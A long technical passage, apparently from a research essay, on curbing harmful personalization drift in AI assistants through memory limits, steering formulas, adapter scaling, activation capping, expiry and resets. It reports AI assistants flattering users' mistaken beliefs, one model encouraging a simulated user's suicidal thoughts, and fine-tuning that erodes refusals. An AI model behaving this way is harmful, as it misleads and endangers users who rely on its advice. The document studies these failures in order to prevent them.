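The simplest cap is a limit on the number of retrieved memories. In tests by Guo and colleagues, GPT-4o mini gave somewhat more harmful answers with ten memories than with one, so a low limit should help a little. But it doesn't control which memories are retrieved. With a limit of one, the woman's question about her tablets might retrieve her kidney disease or her preference for natural remedies, depending on which note the software ranks first. The result also covers only harmful answers, so it doesn't show how many useful memories a limit of one would exclude.

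Another option is to set a minimum relevance for memories. The software compares each memory's embedding with the query's and drops any memory whose similarity falls below a cut-off. Without a cut-off, memory systems usually return something. In *OP-Bench*, they retrieved memories even for queries unrelated to anything the user had discussed. The models then gave each memory token, on average, more than twice as much weight as each query token.

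The same study tested five ways of filtering or condensing memories after retrieval. With GPT-4o mini, the strongest methods improved scores for avoiding excessive personalization by up to 20.0% but lowered scores for recalling past conversations by up to 8.5%. Two milder methods kept recall stable but improved the first score by at most 6.7%.

### Sorting memories by subject

A developer can also limit which subjects a memory may affect. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues tested a mild version of this in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026, listed by the machine-learning conference ICML). They kept every memory in the prompt but grouped them under headings such as health, finance and employment. One version had eleven fixed headings, and another let the model that sorted the memories add a heading when several memories needed one.

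They tested seven models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, on PersistBench. This benchmark measures leakage, in which a memory from one part of life affects an answer about another, as when a note about debts changes the advice on a wedding speech. It also measures how often a model fails to use a memory that would help. These are the averages, with the leakage figures for headings alone calculated from the reported reductions:

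| Limit | Leakage (%) | Failures to use a helpful memory (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None, one unsorted list | 56.2 | 23.3 |
| Fixed headings | 50.5 | 24.4 |
| Flexible headings | 47.4 | 20.7 |
| Instruction to ignore memories unless clearly needed | 28.1 | 31.6 |
| The same instruction with flexible headings | 25.4 | 30.7 |
| Only memories with a similarity above 0.50 | 24.4 | 71.3 |

Flexible headings reduced leakage without reducing useful personalization, and Hannoon and colleagues found less leakage in all seven models. Sorting the memories for all 500 test cases cost at most $6.11. But leakage still occurred in nearly half of the cases, because headings only show the model which memories belong together and don't withhold any. The similarity cut-off does withhold memories, and it reduced leakage the most, but failures to use helpful memories tripled.

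Headings barely reduced sycophancy. The failure rate was 96.5% with the unsorted list and about 95% with the headings. Small improvements can be hard to detect on a test that models fail almost every time, but subject limits also share a weakness with relevance filters because they do little about memories that fit the question. For example, the woman's preference for natural remedies and her question about the tablets both belong under health.

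A stricter system could give the model only the memories filed under the query's subject. The model would still receive her preference, and it might not receive a note she needs it to have. If she asks for a high-protein dinner recipe, the system may class the query as cooking and leave out the note about her kidney disease, although people with kidney disease may need to limit protein. Hannoon and colleagues found that even their headings worked less well for memories that span several subjects. Their test cases also averaged at most about 16 memories, while a long-term user may have hundreds.

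### Scaling the influence on each word

He, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *Context Steering*, adjust the strength of personalization while the model writes. For each new word, the system runs the model with the user's data and without them, then scales the difference between the two results:

score(w) = (1 + λ) log p(w | x, u, c) − λ log p(w | x, c)

Here w is a possible next token, x is the query, u is the user's data and c is the answer so far. The system converts the scores back into probabilities that add up to 1. At λ = 0, the user's data have their full effect, and at λ = −1 they have none, so the model writes the reference answer. Values between −1 and 0 weaken the effect, and values above 0 strengthen it.

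A later formula in the paper raises the ratio of the two probabilities to the power λ. In that formula, setting λ to 0 would remove the effect of the user's data, and setting it to 1 would leave the effect unchanged. The power has to be 1 + λ to match the scoring formula above, so a developer who confused the two formulas would get the limit wrong by 1.

In the two-word example used earlier for KL divergence, the reference model gives "not" a probability of 0.80 and the personalized model gives it 0.30, with "gradually" as the only alternative. Halving the influence of the woman's notes means setting λ to −0.5, which gives each word a weight equal to the square root of its two probabilities multiplied together:

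- "not": √(0.80 × 0.30) ≈ 0.490
- "gradually": √(0.20 × 0.70) ≈ 0.374

The probability of "not" is then 0.490 / (0.490 + 0.374), or about 0.57. The other 43% of answers would still begin a plan for stopping the tablets, more than twice the reference model's 20%. A partial cap can therefore leave a dangerous answer likely. The same setting would lower the probability of the harmless greeting "Hey" from 0.95 to 0.50.

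He and colleagues tested whether people notice when λ changes. They used Llama 2, a model from 2023, to describe films to users whose stated tastes didn't match, such as *Blade Runner 2049* for someone who likes comedies. In one description written at the highest λ, the model presented conversations between the film's androids as humorous. Fifteen participants each rated the same 70 descriptions from 1 to 5 for how personalized they were, without knowing the λ used. Ratings rose as λ went from −1 to 3, with a rank correlation of 0.67. Lowering λ therefore makes answers seem less personal, although the ratings don't measure how much usefulness is lost.

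The paper's main experiments suggest that raising λ does limited damage to factual knowledge. Accuracy on a set of science questions fell by at most 4.6% at λ = 3. But those questions didn't depend on the user, so this result is little evidence about medical advice shaped by someone's beliefs. The main experiments also don't test whether a lower λ makes advice safer.

The method takes about twice as much computation as writing an ordinary answer. The system gets the log-probability difference for every word as it writes, so it could also use the same two runs to look for drift. The method needs access to the model's word probabilities, which closed models may not provide.

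*Do Implicit Personalization and Explicit Styles Conflict?* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a trained equivalent called PsPLUG. PsPLUG converts a summary of the user's history into a vector (a list of numbers), multiplies it by a coefficient α, and places the result before the prompt. At α = 1 the user's history has the strength it had in training, and at α = 0 it has no effect. Generating each word takes only one run of the model, but halving α doesn't necessarily halve the effect on the word probabilities. Setting α to 0 also doesn't exactly restore the reference model, because two other trained vectors stay in the input.

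Song and colleagues varied α while Qwen3-8B wrote news headlines, paper titles and tweets in four requested styles. Changing α had little effect on the results for concise writing but more on those for warm and elaborate writing. Elaborate paper titles became much worse at high values of α. The best setting therefore depends on the request, even among writing tasks. None of these tasks involves advice, so the results don't show how α affects safety.

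### Penalizing distance from the reference model during training

When a developer trains weights for one user, the limit can be part of the training objective. Suppose a reward r measures how much the user likes an answer. A KL penalty subtracts a charge for moving away from the reference model:

average of r(x, y) − β · D(p||q)

Here p is the personalized model, q is the reference model, D(p||q) is the KL divergence between them, and β sets the charge per nat. The model that maximizes this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to:

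q(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

Suppose the woman's ratings make "gradually" worth 2.23 more than "not". The best model under this objective gives "not" a probability of 0.30 when β = 1 and 0.57 when β = 2. Doubling β has the same effect here as halving the influence of her notes in Context Steering, and both also weaken the changes she likes.

The penalty limits the trained model's average divergence from the reference model. The reference model has zero divergence from itself, so its penalty is zero. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and the trained model does at least as well on the objective as the reference model, its average divergence is at most 1/β, or 10 nats per answer when β = 0.1. Because this limit applies to the average over the training queries, the model could stay close to the reference on a thousand recipe queries and move far from it on a few questions about medicine.

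The penalty also doesn't depend on how harmful a change is. It would be over four times as high for the harmless switch to "Hey" as for the shift toward stopping the tablets. To prevent the medical change, a developer needs a reward that includes safety as well as the user's approval.

PsPLUG's training also uses the reference model, though in a different formula. For each text, Song and colleagues measure how much more likely the personalized model is to produce it than the reference model is. Training raises this figure for text the user wrote, relative to text the reference model wrote for the same prompt. The model therefore learns what distinguishes the user from the reference model, but the comparison doesn't separate her writing habits from her mistaken beliefs.

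### Limiting the size or scale of an adapter

An adapter's rank, the number of columns in its matrix B, limits how many independent directions the adapter can change in a layer's output, but not how far the output can move in those directions. A model's refusals can depend on very few directions. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu et al., 2026) describes earlier work that influenced whether models refuse by changing activations along a single direction. Even an adapter with a very low rank might therefore weaken refusals.

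A developer can limit the distance by adding a scale s, so that the layer uses W + sBA instead of W + BA. Setting s to 0.5 halves the adapter's effect on that layer's output for the same input, and setting it to 0 removes the effect. Later layers may enlarge or cancel the remaining effect, so halving s doesn't necessarily halve the change in the answer.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's safety training. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 on Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers. On a test of harmful requests, the rate of harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. Fine-tuning on Dolly, another set of ordinary instructions, had a similar but smaller effect.

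The damage was uneven, with malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning consistently among the weaker categories, so a safety test on other subjects could have missed much of it. Adding examples of safe behaviour to the training data helped, but even the best mixture left GPT-3.5 Turbo at 19.7%. These models are long out of date, and the data weren't one person's chats, so the rates don't apply to a current user's adapter. But the study shows that checking the training data for harmful content isn't enough.

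*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) notes that researchers have found safety losses both when they train the whole model and when they train only an adapter. *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) deals with adapters that specialize a model in one subject. If an adapter's training data contain no safety examples, the combined model may stop refusing harmful requests. The paper proposes a way to restore the refusals afterwards.

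Other methods limit which changes an adapter can make. *CSULoRA* (2026) corrects an adapter after training, without retraining it. It calculates the smallest change that weakens the parts least consistent with the model's safety training, and keeps the adapter's rank the same. The paper also describes SPLoRA, which removes the adapter from layers where it is likely to harm safety, and AlignGuard-LoRA, which restricts safety-related changes during training. A developer correcting a single user's adapter would have to test how many of the user's preferences survive as well as how many refusals return.

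Capping how strongly a model adapts can reduce the benefit of personalization. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026) trained an adapter on each user's own records, on top of one trained for the general task. For film tagging, the personal adapter raised the score by 12.7 points across all queries, while an adapter trained on a different user's records raised it by only 1.2. Most of the gain therefore came from the user's own history, and a cap that removed the adapter would lose it.

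The loss would be smaller for many users. People with many queries dominate the 12.7-point average gain. When every user counts equally, the gain is 3.0 points, and another user's records could provide 1.0 of those. For rephrasing tweets and writing paper titles, the personal adapter lowered the score by less than a point, so removing it wouldn't reduce performance. These comparisons measure usefulness and don't show how the adapters affect safety.

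### Keeping activations in the assistant's usual range

Lu and colleagues developed a cap for a different kind of drift, in which a model gradually stops behaving like its usual assistant character during a conversation. They compared a model's average activations when it answered normally with its average activations when it played 275 other characters. The difference between the two averages is a direction called the Assistant Axis. Activations further along it are more typical of the usual assistant.

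Activation capping sets a minimum position along this axis:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h,v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the axis, ⟨h,v⟩ is the activation's position along it and τ is the minimum. Suppose v has length 1 and τ is 5. An activation at 7 stays as it is, because min(2, 0) is 0. An activation at 3 gives min(−2, 0), which is −2, so the formula adds 2v and moves it to 5. Activation capping corrects any activation below the minimum, whereas FPPS relies on a factuality probe.

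The researchers tested the cap on 1,100 prompts with instructions to play a character who would help with something harmful. In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, it reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. They chose the layers and the minimum by comparing many settings on these kinds of tests, so the cap may do somewhat worse on new ones. Neither was a frontier model, and they didn't test models trained to reason.

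Long conversations may be more relevant to personalization. In simulated conversations, models stayed close to their usual character when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts. When the researchers replayed the same user messages with the cap applied, the model recognized the signs of serious distress. This case was chosen to show the problem, so it doesn't establish how often the cap would help.

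The four ability tests involve no stored memories, so they don't measure how much the cap reduces personalization. It is also unclear whether the cap would stop the plan for the woman's tablets, because a model can give bad medical advice in the calm, helpful voice of its usual character, and its activations might then stay above the minimum.

### Why one limit suits few users

A single limit treats helpful and harmful influences alike. Suppose the reference model warns the woman against ibuprofen in 5% of its answers, and the personalized model does so in 90% because of her kidney disease. If each answer depends on one choice between two words, Context Steering would have these effects on her two questions:

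| λ | Advises against stopping the tablets | Warns against ibuprofen |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (no influence) | 80% | 5% |
| −0.75 | 70% | 16% |
| −0.5 | 57% | 41% |
| −0.25 | 43% | 71% |
| 0 (full influence) | 30% | 90% |

Any change to the cap that makes the first answer safer makes the second more dangerous. A separate cap for health questions wouldn't help, because both questions are about medicines.

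Users also differ in how much protection they need. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, memory added far more harmful answers for Deborah, who relied on the assistant emotionally, than for Evan, who mostly discussed his daily routine. If a cap strict enough for Deborah also applied to Evan, it would remove as much personalization from his answers as from hers but prevent fewer harmful ones.

The user's language can matter too. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, calculated the Assistant Axis of Qwen3-32B separately in 31 languages. Two calculations of the English axis had a cosine similarity of 0.969, and two of the Swahili axis had a similarity of 0.886. The English axis had a similarity of 0.911 to the Spanish axis but only 0.378 to the Swahili one, so random variation alone is unlikely to explain the difference between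 English and Swahili.

Yoo and colleagues then checked the minimum that Lu and colleagues had set using English. The model's normal state was above this minimum in English but below it in each of the other 30 languages. The cap would therefore change the model's normal state in all 30, generally most in the languages with the least text on the web. Yoo and colleagues measured activations but not the answers the model gives under the cap, so it isn't known whether a Swahili speaker's answers would get better or worse. They suggest setting a separate minimum for each language.

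For the woman's two questions, the limit would have to differ between her notes. The system could keep her kidney disease at full strength and leave out her distrust of doctors and her preference for natural remedies whenever she asks about medicines. He and colleagues describe a version of Context Steering that scales each piece of context separately, with computation that grows in proportion to the number of pieces. But they also say the method's main limitation is combining several pieces, because it is unclear how to make each one affect only the part of the answer it should.

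## Memory expiry and periodic resets

A cap limits how strongly the user's data affect an answer, while expiry and resets limit how long. Expiry removes memories one at a time according to a rule, and a reset removes many or all of them at once. Neither requires a reference answer, but either can remove the note about the woman's kidneys along with the notes that led to the plan for stopping her tablets.

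Some evidence suggests that keeping less history helps. Sun and colleagues varied the share of each user's history included in the prompt, and all three models they tested answered fewer factual questions correctly as the share grew. The questions in their benchmark, PFQABench, resemble the user's past chats, so accuracy would probably fall less with ordinary questions. The researchers varied the amount of history but not its age, so the result doesn't support deleting the oldest notes first.

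### PersistBench

Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, measured how often 18 models misuse stored memories. Their benchmark, which several of the remedies described earlier were tested on, has 500 cases. Each consists of a query and a list of 4 to 16 memories:

- 200 cases test for leakage between unrelated parts of the user's life.
- In 200 cases, the query needs an objective answer, but the memories include a belief or trait of the user's. The model fails if it defers to that belief or trait, which is memory-induced sycophancy.
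- In 100 cases, a good answer depends on a memory, and the model fails if it doesn't make full use of it.

These are the failure rates for five of the models, in per cent, with the median for all 18:

| Model | Leakage | Sycophancy | Helpful memory not fully used |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.0 | 59.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-4o | 13.0 | 88.0 | 53.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.0 | 87.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5 | 100.0 | 4.0 |
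| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 91.0 | 100.0 | 12.0 |
| Median of 18 models | 53 | 97.8 | 16.5 |

The failure rates for leakage and sycophancy are higher than they would be for single answers, because the model answered each case three times and failed if any answer was bad. A model with a 53% failure rate could have given a bad answer only about 22% of the time, since 1 − 0.78³ is about 0.53. Pulipaka and colleagues also used a search procedure to find cases that provoke failures, so the rates don't estimate how often memory does harm in everyday use.

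The memories did contribute, though. When the researchers randomly swapped memories between cases, leakage fell to between a half and a twelfth of its former rate. Switching memory off also substantially reduced sycophancy.

PersistBench doesn't test expiry, because its memories have no ages. But a stricter version of the similarity cut-off described earlier lowered the average sycophancy failure rate from 88% to 14%, while raising the rate of failure to use a helpful memory from 20% to 97%. To be useful, an expiry rule has to be better than this cut-off at separating harmful memories from helpful ones.

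### Deleting memories by age

The 2025 survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* sorts forgetting rules into those based on time, frequency of use and importance. The simplest rule gives every memory the same lifetime, such as 90 days. Users can easily understand it and predict what it will delete.

Facts go out of date at different speeds. A trip planned for July is over by August, while chronic kidney disease lasts for years. For the trip, it would be better to base expiry on the date of the event.

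A fixed lifetime also does little to remove beliefs that come up often. If the woman says every few weeks that she prefers natural remedies, the system can save a newly dated note each time, so the belief stays in memory after the older notes expire.

### Deleting memories that go unused

Zhong, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *MemoryBank*, proposed a rule modelled on the forgetting curve from psychology:

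R = exp(−t/S)

R is how much of the memory remains, t is the time since the system last recalled it, and S is its strength. S starts at 1. Each recall adds 1 to S and sets t back to 0.

The formula doesn't specify the unit of time or the level at which a system should delete a memory. *Embedded AI Companion System on Edge Devices* (2026) describes a version that measures time in days and deletes a memory when R falls below a minimum. With a minimum of 0.1, that version would delete an unused memory after 2.3 days.

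A slower version might start with S = 30 days. An unused memory then reaches 0.1 when

t = −30 × ln(0.1) ≈ 69 days

Suppose the woman mentions her kidney disease once, on 1 January, and the system doesn't recall it after that. She often asks about food and herbal teas, and the system recalls her preference for natural remedies each time. The note about her kidneys disappears around 11 March. When she asks about ibuprofen in April, the assistant tells her it is usually fine.

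Her preference takes longer to expire after every recall. If each recall adds another 30 days to S, after five recalls S is 180 days, and the preference would last 414 days without use. A larger starting value for S would keep the kidney note longer, but it would also keep the preference longer.

The rule favors memories that are used often, whether or not they are true or important. A note that influences many answers is recalled many times, so the notes most likely to cause drift are also the most likely to be kept.

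There is little evidence about how such rules work over months. Zhong and colleagues tested recall with ten days of simulated conversations, and they wanted forgetting to make a companion seem more natural, not to prevent drift. The tests of the companion system didn't simulate the passage of time. *FadeMem* (2026), which combines relevance, frequency and time, reports using 45% less storage while retaining critical information better than other systems. But using less storage doesn't necessarily limit drift, since one short note can be enough to change the advice about the tablets.

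### Different lifetimes for different facts

A system can also set the lifetime by the kind of fact. Edogun, Obigwe and Mehmood (2026), in *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory*, measure time in conversation turns and give each memory a weight w that starts at 1:

w = exp(−λ₀ · e^(−0.15k) · t)

Here t is the number of turns since the last recall, k is the number of recalls, and λ₀ depends on the type of fact. A memory leaves the main store when w falls below 0.1:

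| Type of fact | λ₀ | Never recalled | Recalled ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core fact about the user | 0 | Never leaves | Never leaves |
| Active context | 0.05 | 46 turns | 206 turns |
| Passing state | 0.69 | 3 turns | 15 turns |

If the system classed her kidney disease as a core fact, it would stay in memory. But the system might class her distrust of doctors the same way, because that is also a lasting fact about her.

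When a memory leaves the main store, this system moves it to an archive. The software searches both the store and the archive on every query, so a faded note can still reach the model. This protects the kidney note if the system misclassifies it, but it also means fading does little to limit drift.

Edogun and colleagues also point out that every retrieval strengthens the memories it returns, so running test questions changes the memory under test. They avoided this by opening the store in read-only mode. A provider that replays fixed health questions would face the same problem, which is another reason to use a copy of the woman's memory. Otherwise, the questions would keep her notes about medicine from expiring.

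In *Fortunate Recall*, Mullick and Tüzün (2026) sort memories into eleven categories, each with its own half-life (the time in which a memory's weight falls by half). The half-life is 19 days for identity, 12 for health, 6 for preferences and habits, and 4 for logistics. They treat a chronic illness like a fact about identity and let an acute one expire. After 30 days without use, the kidney disease would keep about 33% of its weight and the preference for natural remedies about 3%. The software uses these weights when it ranks memories. Frequent use slows the decline, so a preference she keeps repeating would last.

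On the researchers' own benchmark of 516 questions about changing facts, their system answered 31.2% correctly, compared with 18.6% for Mem0, and made up answers to 13.0%, compared with 32.2% for Mem0. Expiry did not seem to reduce the system's usefulness much, since it also scored 75.2% on LongMemEval, a standard test of long-term memory.

The categories themselves helped less than these figures suggest. When Mullick and Tüzün replaced them with general rules for outdated facts, the share of correct answers barely changed, but the share of made-up answers rose from 12.0% to 24.2%. The categories may therefore help the system avoid inventing facts more than they help it find the right ones.

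### What a wrong deletion costs

A rule that deletes outdated facts must first recognize them. Vinayaka (2026), in *When Should LLM Agents Forget?*, measured the effect of mistakes at this step. The test used invented facts that change, such as a user who lives in Boston and later moves to Austin. Each memory had a label, such as current or outdated, and the system deleted most memories labelled as no longer current. For comparison, the models also answered from an unlabelled list of all the memories.

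With perfect labels, deletion raised accuracy by 18.6 points for GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and by 23.0 points for a Claude Sonnet model. Vinayaka then replaced a growing share of the labels with wrong ones. When about half were wrong, deletion lowered accuracy by 17.6 to 18.1 points. Deletion broke even when 67% to 76% of the labels were correct, depending on the model.

The two kinds of mistake were not equally costly. In a test with Claude Haiku 4.5, Vinayaka made the system either keep outdated facts or delete current ones. The table shows the gain over the plain list, in percentage points:

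| Error rate | Outdated facts kept | Current facts deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | +18.0 | +4.7 |
| 40% | +10.7 | −3.3 |

These questions covered facts such as where someone lives or works. Deleting a record of an illness can do far more harm than one wrong answer in a test, so the system should require stronger evidence before removing a health note.

Keeping every memory and only labelling the outdated ones raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy by 15.7 points when the labels were right but lowered it by 11.8 points when many were wrong. The correct fact was still in memory, but the wrong labels apparently kept the model from using it. Vinayaka's best practical method was to test deletion on a sample of similar questions and use it only if it helped. This gave 65.5% accuracy, compared with 64.1% for always deleting and 56.9% for the plain list.

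Even perfect labels wouldn't solve the woman's main problem, because her preference for natural remedies isn't outdated. Outdated preferences do mislead models, as one MemSyco-Bench task shows, but the beliefs most likely to cause harmful drift are often ones the user still holds.

### Hiding old facts instead of deleting them

In *What Should an Agent Forget?*, Li and Li (2026) keep the full history and decide for each query which parts the model may use. If a user has changed jobs, the model gets only the new job for a question about her employer, but can get both for a question about her career. A language model reads the history, picks out the relevant facts and hides those that a later fact has replaced.

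With GPT-5.6 Luna, no longer hiding old facts lowered accuracy by 23 points on questions about long conversations, 33 points on updated facts and 23 points on chains of changing facts. The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of hiding them, because the version without hiding presented old facts as active. A plain history with dates would have made the changes easier for the model to detect.

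The advantage for the woman is that the system can undo a mistake. If it hides the note about her kidney disease when she asks for a recipe, the note is still there when she asks about ibuprofen. But a model has to go through her history for every query. The hidden note also remains stored, which matters if she wanted it deleted for privacy.

### Resetting a conversation, a memory store or an adapter

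A reset can apply at three levels, and each leaves different data behind.

Starting a new conversation removes the earlier messages from the model's input but leaves the stored memory. If the assistant praised hawthorn extract in an earlier conversation, that praise no longer affects its answers directly, but a saved note about it might. The unpersonalized options in ChatGPT and Gemini come closer to a full reset, but only temporarily, because the stored memory is unchanged when the user next opens an ordinary chat.

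Clearing the memory store removes the notes, but a system that also draws on past chats can infer the same preference again. *MemCut* (2026) tested this with 456 invented secrets, each of which left traces elsewhere in the user's history. Deleting the message that disclosed a secret often stopped the memory system from revealing it. But a model could still recover 39% to 76% of the secrets from what remained, even after a language model had chosen ten more messages to delete. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) gives a similar example, in which other messages still refer indirectly to a deleted fact.

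*MemCut* designed its secrets to leave traces, so its figures don't measure how often this happens to real users. But a woman who has asked about herbal teas for a year has left plenty of evidence of what she likes. To remove her preference, a provider would have to delete the notes and any summary based on them, and delete the old chats or at least block the system's access to them.

The provider can compare the personalized model with the reference model right after a reset to check whether it worked. The difference should be no larger than the noise floor. If it is larger, some of the user's data are probably still reaching the model.

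A provider can reset an adapter by detaching its weights and training new ones. If it trains them on the same chats, the same habits will return. The reset helps only if the provider removes the harmful examples first, or if the old adapter had picked up errors through repeated rounds of training.

Resets of this kind have a longer history in image recognition, where some classifiers keep adjusting their weights to cope with changing conditions such as fog or blur. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) tested such methods on long streams of images. All but one eventually did worse than a classifier that never adapted. A simple method that returned to the original weights at regular intervals did as well as or better than the more elaborate ones.

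*Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2024) describes a method that doesn't use a fixed schedule, but monitors how far the model has moved and adjusts the adaptation accordingly. Both results concern classifiers that can quickly readapt from the next few images. A personal assistant that loses information about its user's kidneys may be unable to relearn it for months, until she mentions them again.

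### How quickly drift returns

A reset helps little if the drift returns immediately. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) measured how drift develops within a conversation by calculating the KL divergence at each turn between the word probabilities of a tested model and those of GPT-4.1, the reference model.

In one task, the model had to rewrite a passage as three bullet points in a formal tone, within a word limit. The user then kept asking for things that conflicted with these rules, such as a personal anecdote. Over eight turns, the divergence fluctuated around a level instead of growing steadily.

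To estimate that level, Dongre and colleagues fitted a line to the change from one turn to the next:

Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + b·Dₜ

Dₜ is the divergence at turn t. The expected change is zero when D = −a/b, so that is the estimated level. For Llama 3.1 8B, a was 29.2 and b was −1.432, which gives 20.4. In other runs, the researchers reminded the model of the original rules at turns 3 and 6, and the estimate fell to 17.6. These are the results for all three models in the table of estimates:

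| Model | Level without reminders | Level with reminders |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14.8 | 15.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.4 | 17.6 |

The reminders lowered the estimate for two models and slightly raised it for Llama 3.1 70B. Dongre and colleagues interpret the negative values of b as a force that pulls the model back toward its usual level. But chance alone would also produce a value near −1. If the divergence at each turn were a random number around 15, unrelated to the turn before, a lower value would usually follow a high one, and the fit would give a ≈ 15 and b ≈ −1. For Llama 3.1 70B without reminders, a was 15.5 and b was −1.05.

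The estimate of 17.6 is especially uncertain. With reminders, b was −2.444 for Llama 3.1 8B. According to the fitted equation, a divergence 1 point above the level would swing to 1.4 points below it on the next turn and 2.1 points above it on the turn after that, moving further from the level each time. Eight turns give only seven changes per conversation to fit, which is too few to tell whether the model really behaves this way.

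The choice of reference also affects the numbers. Much of the 20.4 divergence is probably a permanent difference between Llama and GPT-4.1, which no reset or reminder could remove. If the reference were the same model, the divergence would start near zero, and any increase would be easier to interpret.

In a second set of tests, the tested models played customers who were shopping or booking flights. Reminding them of their goals lowered the average divergence by 6% to 12%, and a judge model rated their replies 16% to 27% higher. This is better evidence that reminders help, but it concerns how well a model sticks to a role. Neither task involved a real user or a stored memory.

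If drift in a personal assistant also levelled off within a few turns, starting a new conversation would help only briefly. Drift from stored memory could be slower, because the memory grows over months. Sun and colleagues' result suggests that more history does more damage, but none of these studies tracked a real user's memory long enough to measure how fast the damage builds.

### How often to reset

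The right interval depends on that speed. Suppose that drift starts at zero after a reset and rises toward a fixed level, reaching 63% of it after c days. If the provider resets the memory every P days, the average drift, as a share of that level, is:

1 − (c/P) · (1 − e^(−P/c))

With a reset every 30 days, this gives:

| Time to reach 63% of the level (c) | Average drift, as a share of the level |
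|---|---|
| 1 day | 97% |
| 1 week | 77% |
| 6 months | 8% |

A monthly reset would be almost useless in the first case and very effective in the last. But the formula also applies to useful personalization. If the assistant takes six months to learn what a user needs, a monthly reset removes 92% of the benefit of that learning on average. Regular resets therefore make sense only if harmful drift builds up more slowly than useful adaptation.

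For the woman, the reverse could easily happen. In the first week after a reset, she asks about herbal teas and mentions that she prefers natural remedies, but her kidney disease doesn't come up for months. The assistant is then likely to once again offer her the plan for stopping the tablets, and it can't warn her about ibuprofen.

A partial reset would suit her better. The provider could clear her stored opinions and any inferred traits, but keep medical facts until she corrects them. Once or twice a year, the assistant could ask whether she still has kidney disease instead of letting the note expire. The question would interrupt her briefly, but the system would no longer treat her silence as evidence that she has recovered.

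The provider could also reset a memory only when there is evidence of harmful drift, such as worse answers to the fixed test questions. Users whose assistants still work well would then keep their memories, but resets would come later than under a fixed schedule because the provider would first have to collect enough evidence.

### What users lose

The most common drawback of clearing memory is that users have to repeat themselves. After a full reset, a vegetarian has to explain again what she eats, and someone working on a long project has to describe it from the beginning. Users will notice these gaps and can fill them.

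Missing safety facts are more dangerous because the user may not notice they are gone. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Will My Assistant Remember My Allergy?*, tested an assistant on a device with limited memory. The user mentions in passing that penicillin gives her a rash, and days later she asks what to take for a sinus infection. With the full conversation in memory, the assistant recalled the allergy 97% of the time. When it had to compress its memory, it recalled the allergy at most 1% of the time with every method tested. Compression isn't the same as expiry by age, but the example shows the same weakness as the rule based on disuse, because people often mention an important fact only once.

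Some users are also attached to the assistant as it is. In February 2023, the companion app Replika removed its erotic role play, and many users felt that their companion had changed. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI*, found that users who saw the updated companion as a different one tended to mourn the old one and value the new one less. However, the update removed a feature rather than users' memories, and people who choose a companion app may be more attached than people who ask an assistant about tax.

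A full memory reset could still have a similar effect on someone like Deborah, the emotionally reliant user in PS-Bench. A provider could warn her, show her which notes it plans to remove, and let her keep the ones about her friends and family. But if it also let her keep every belief she is fond of, the reset would remove little of the drift.
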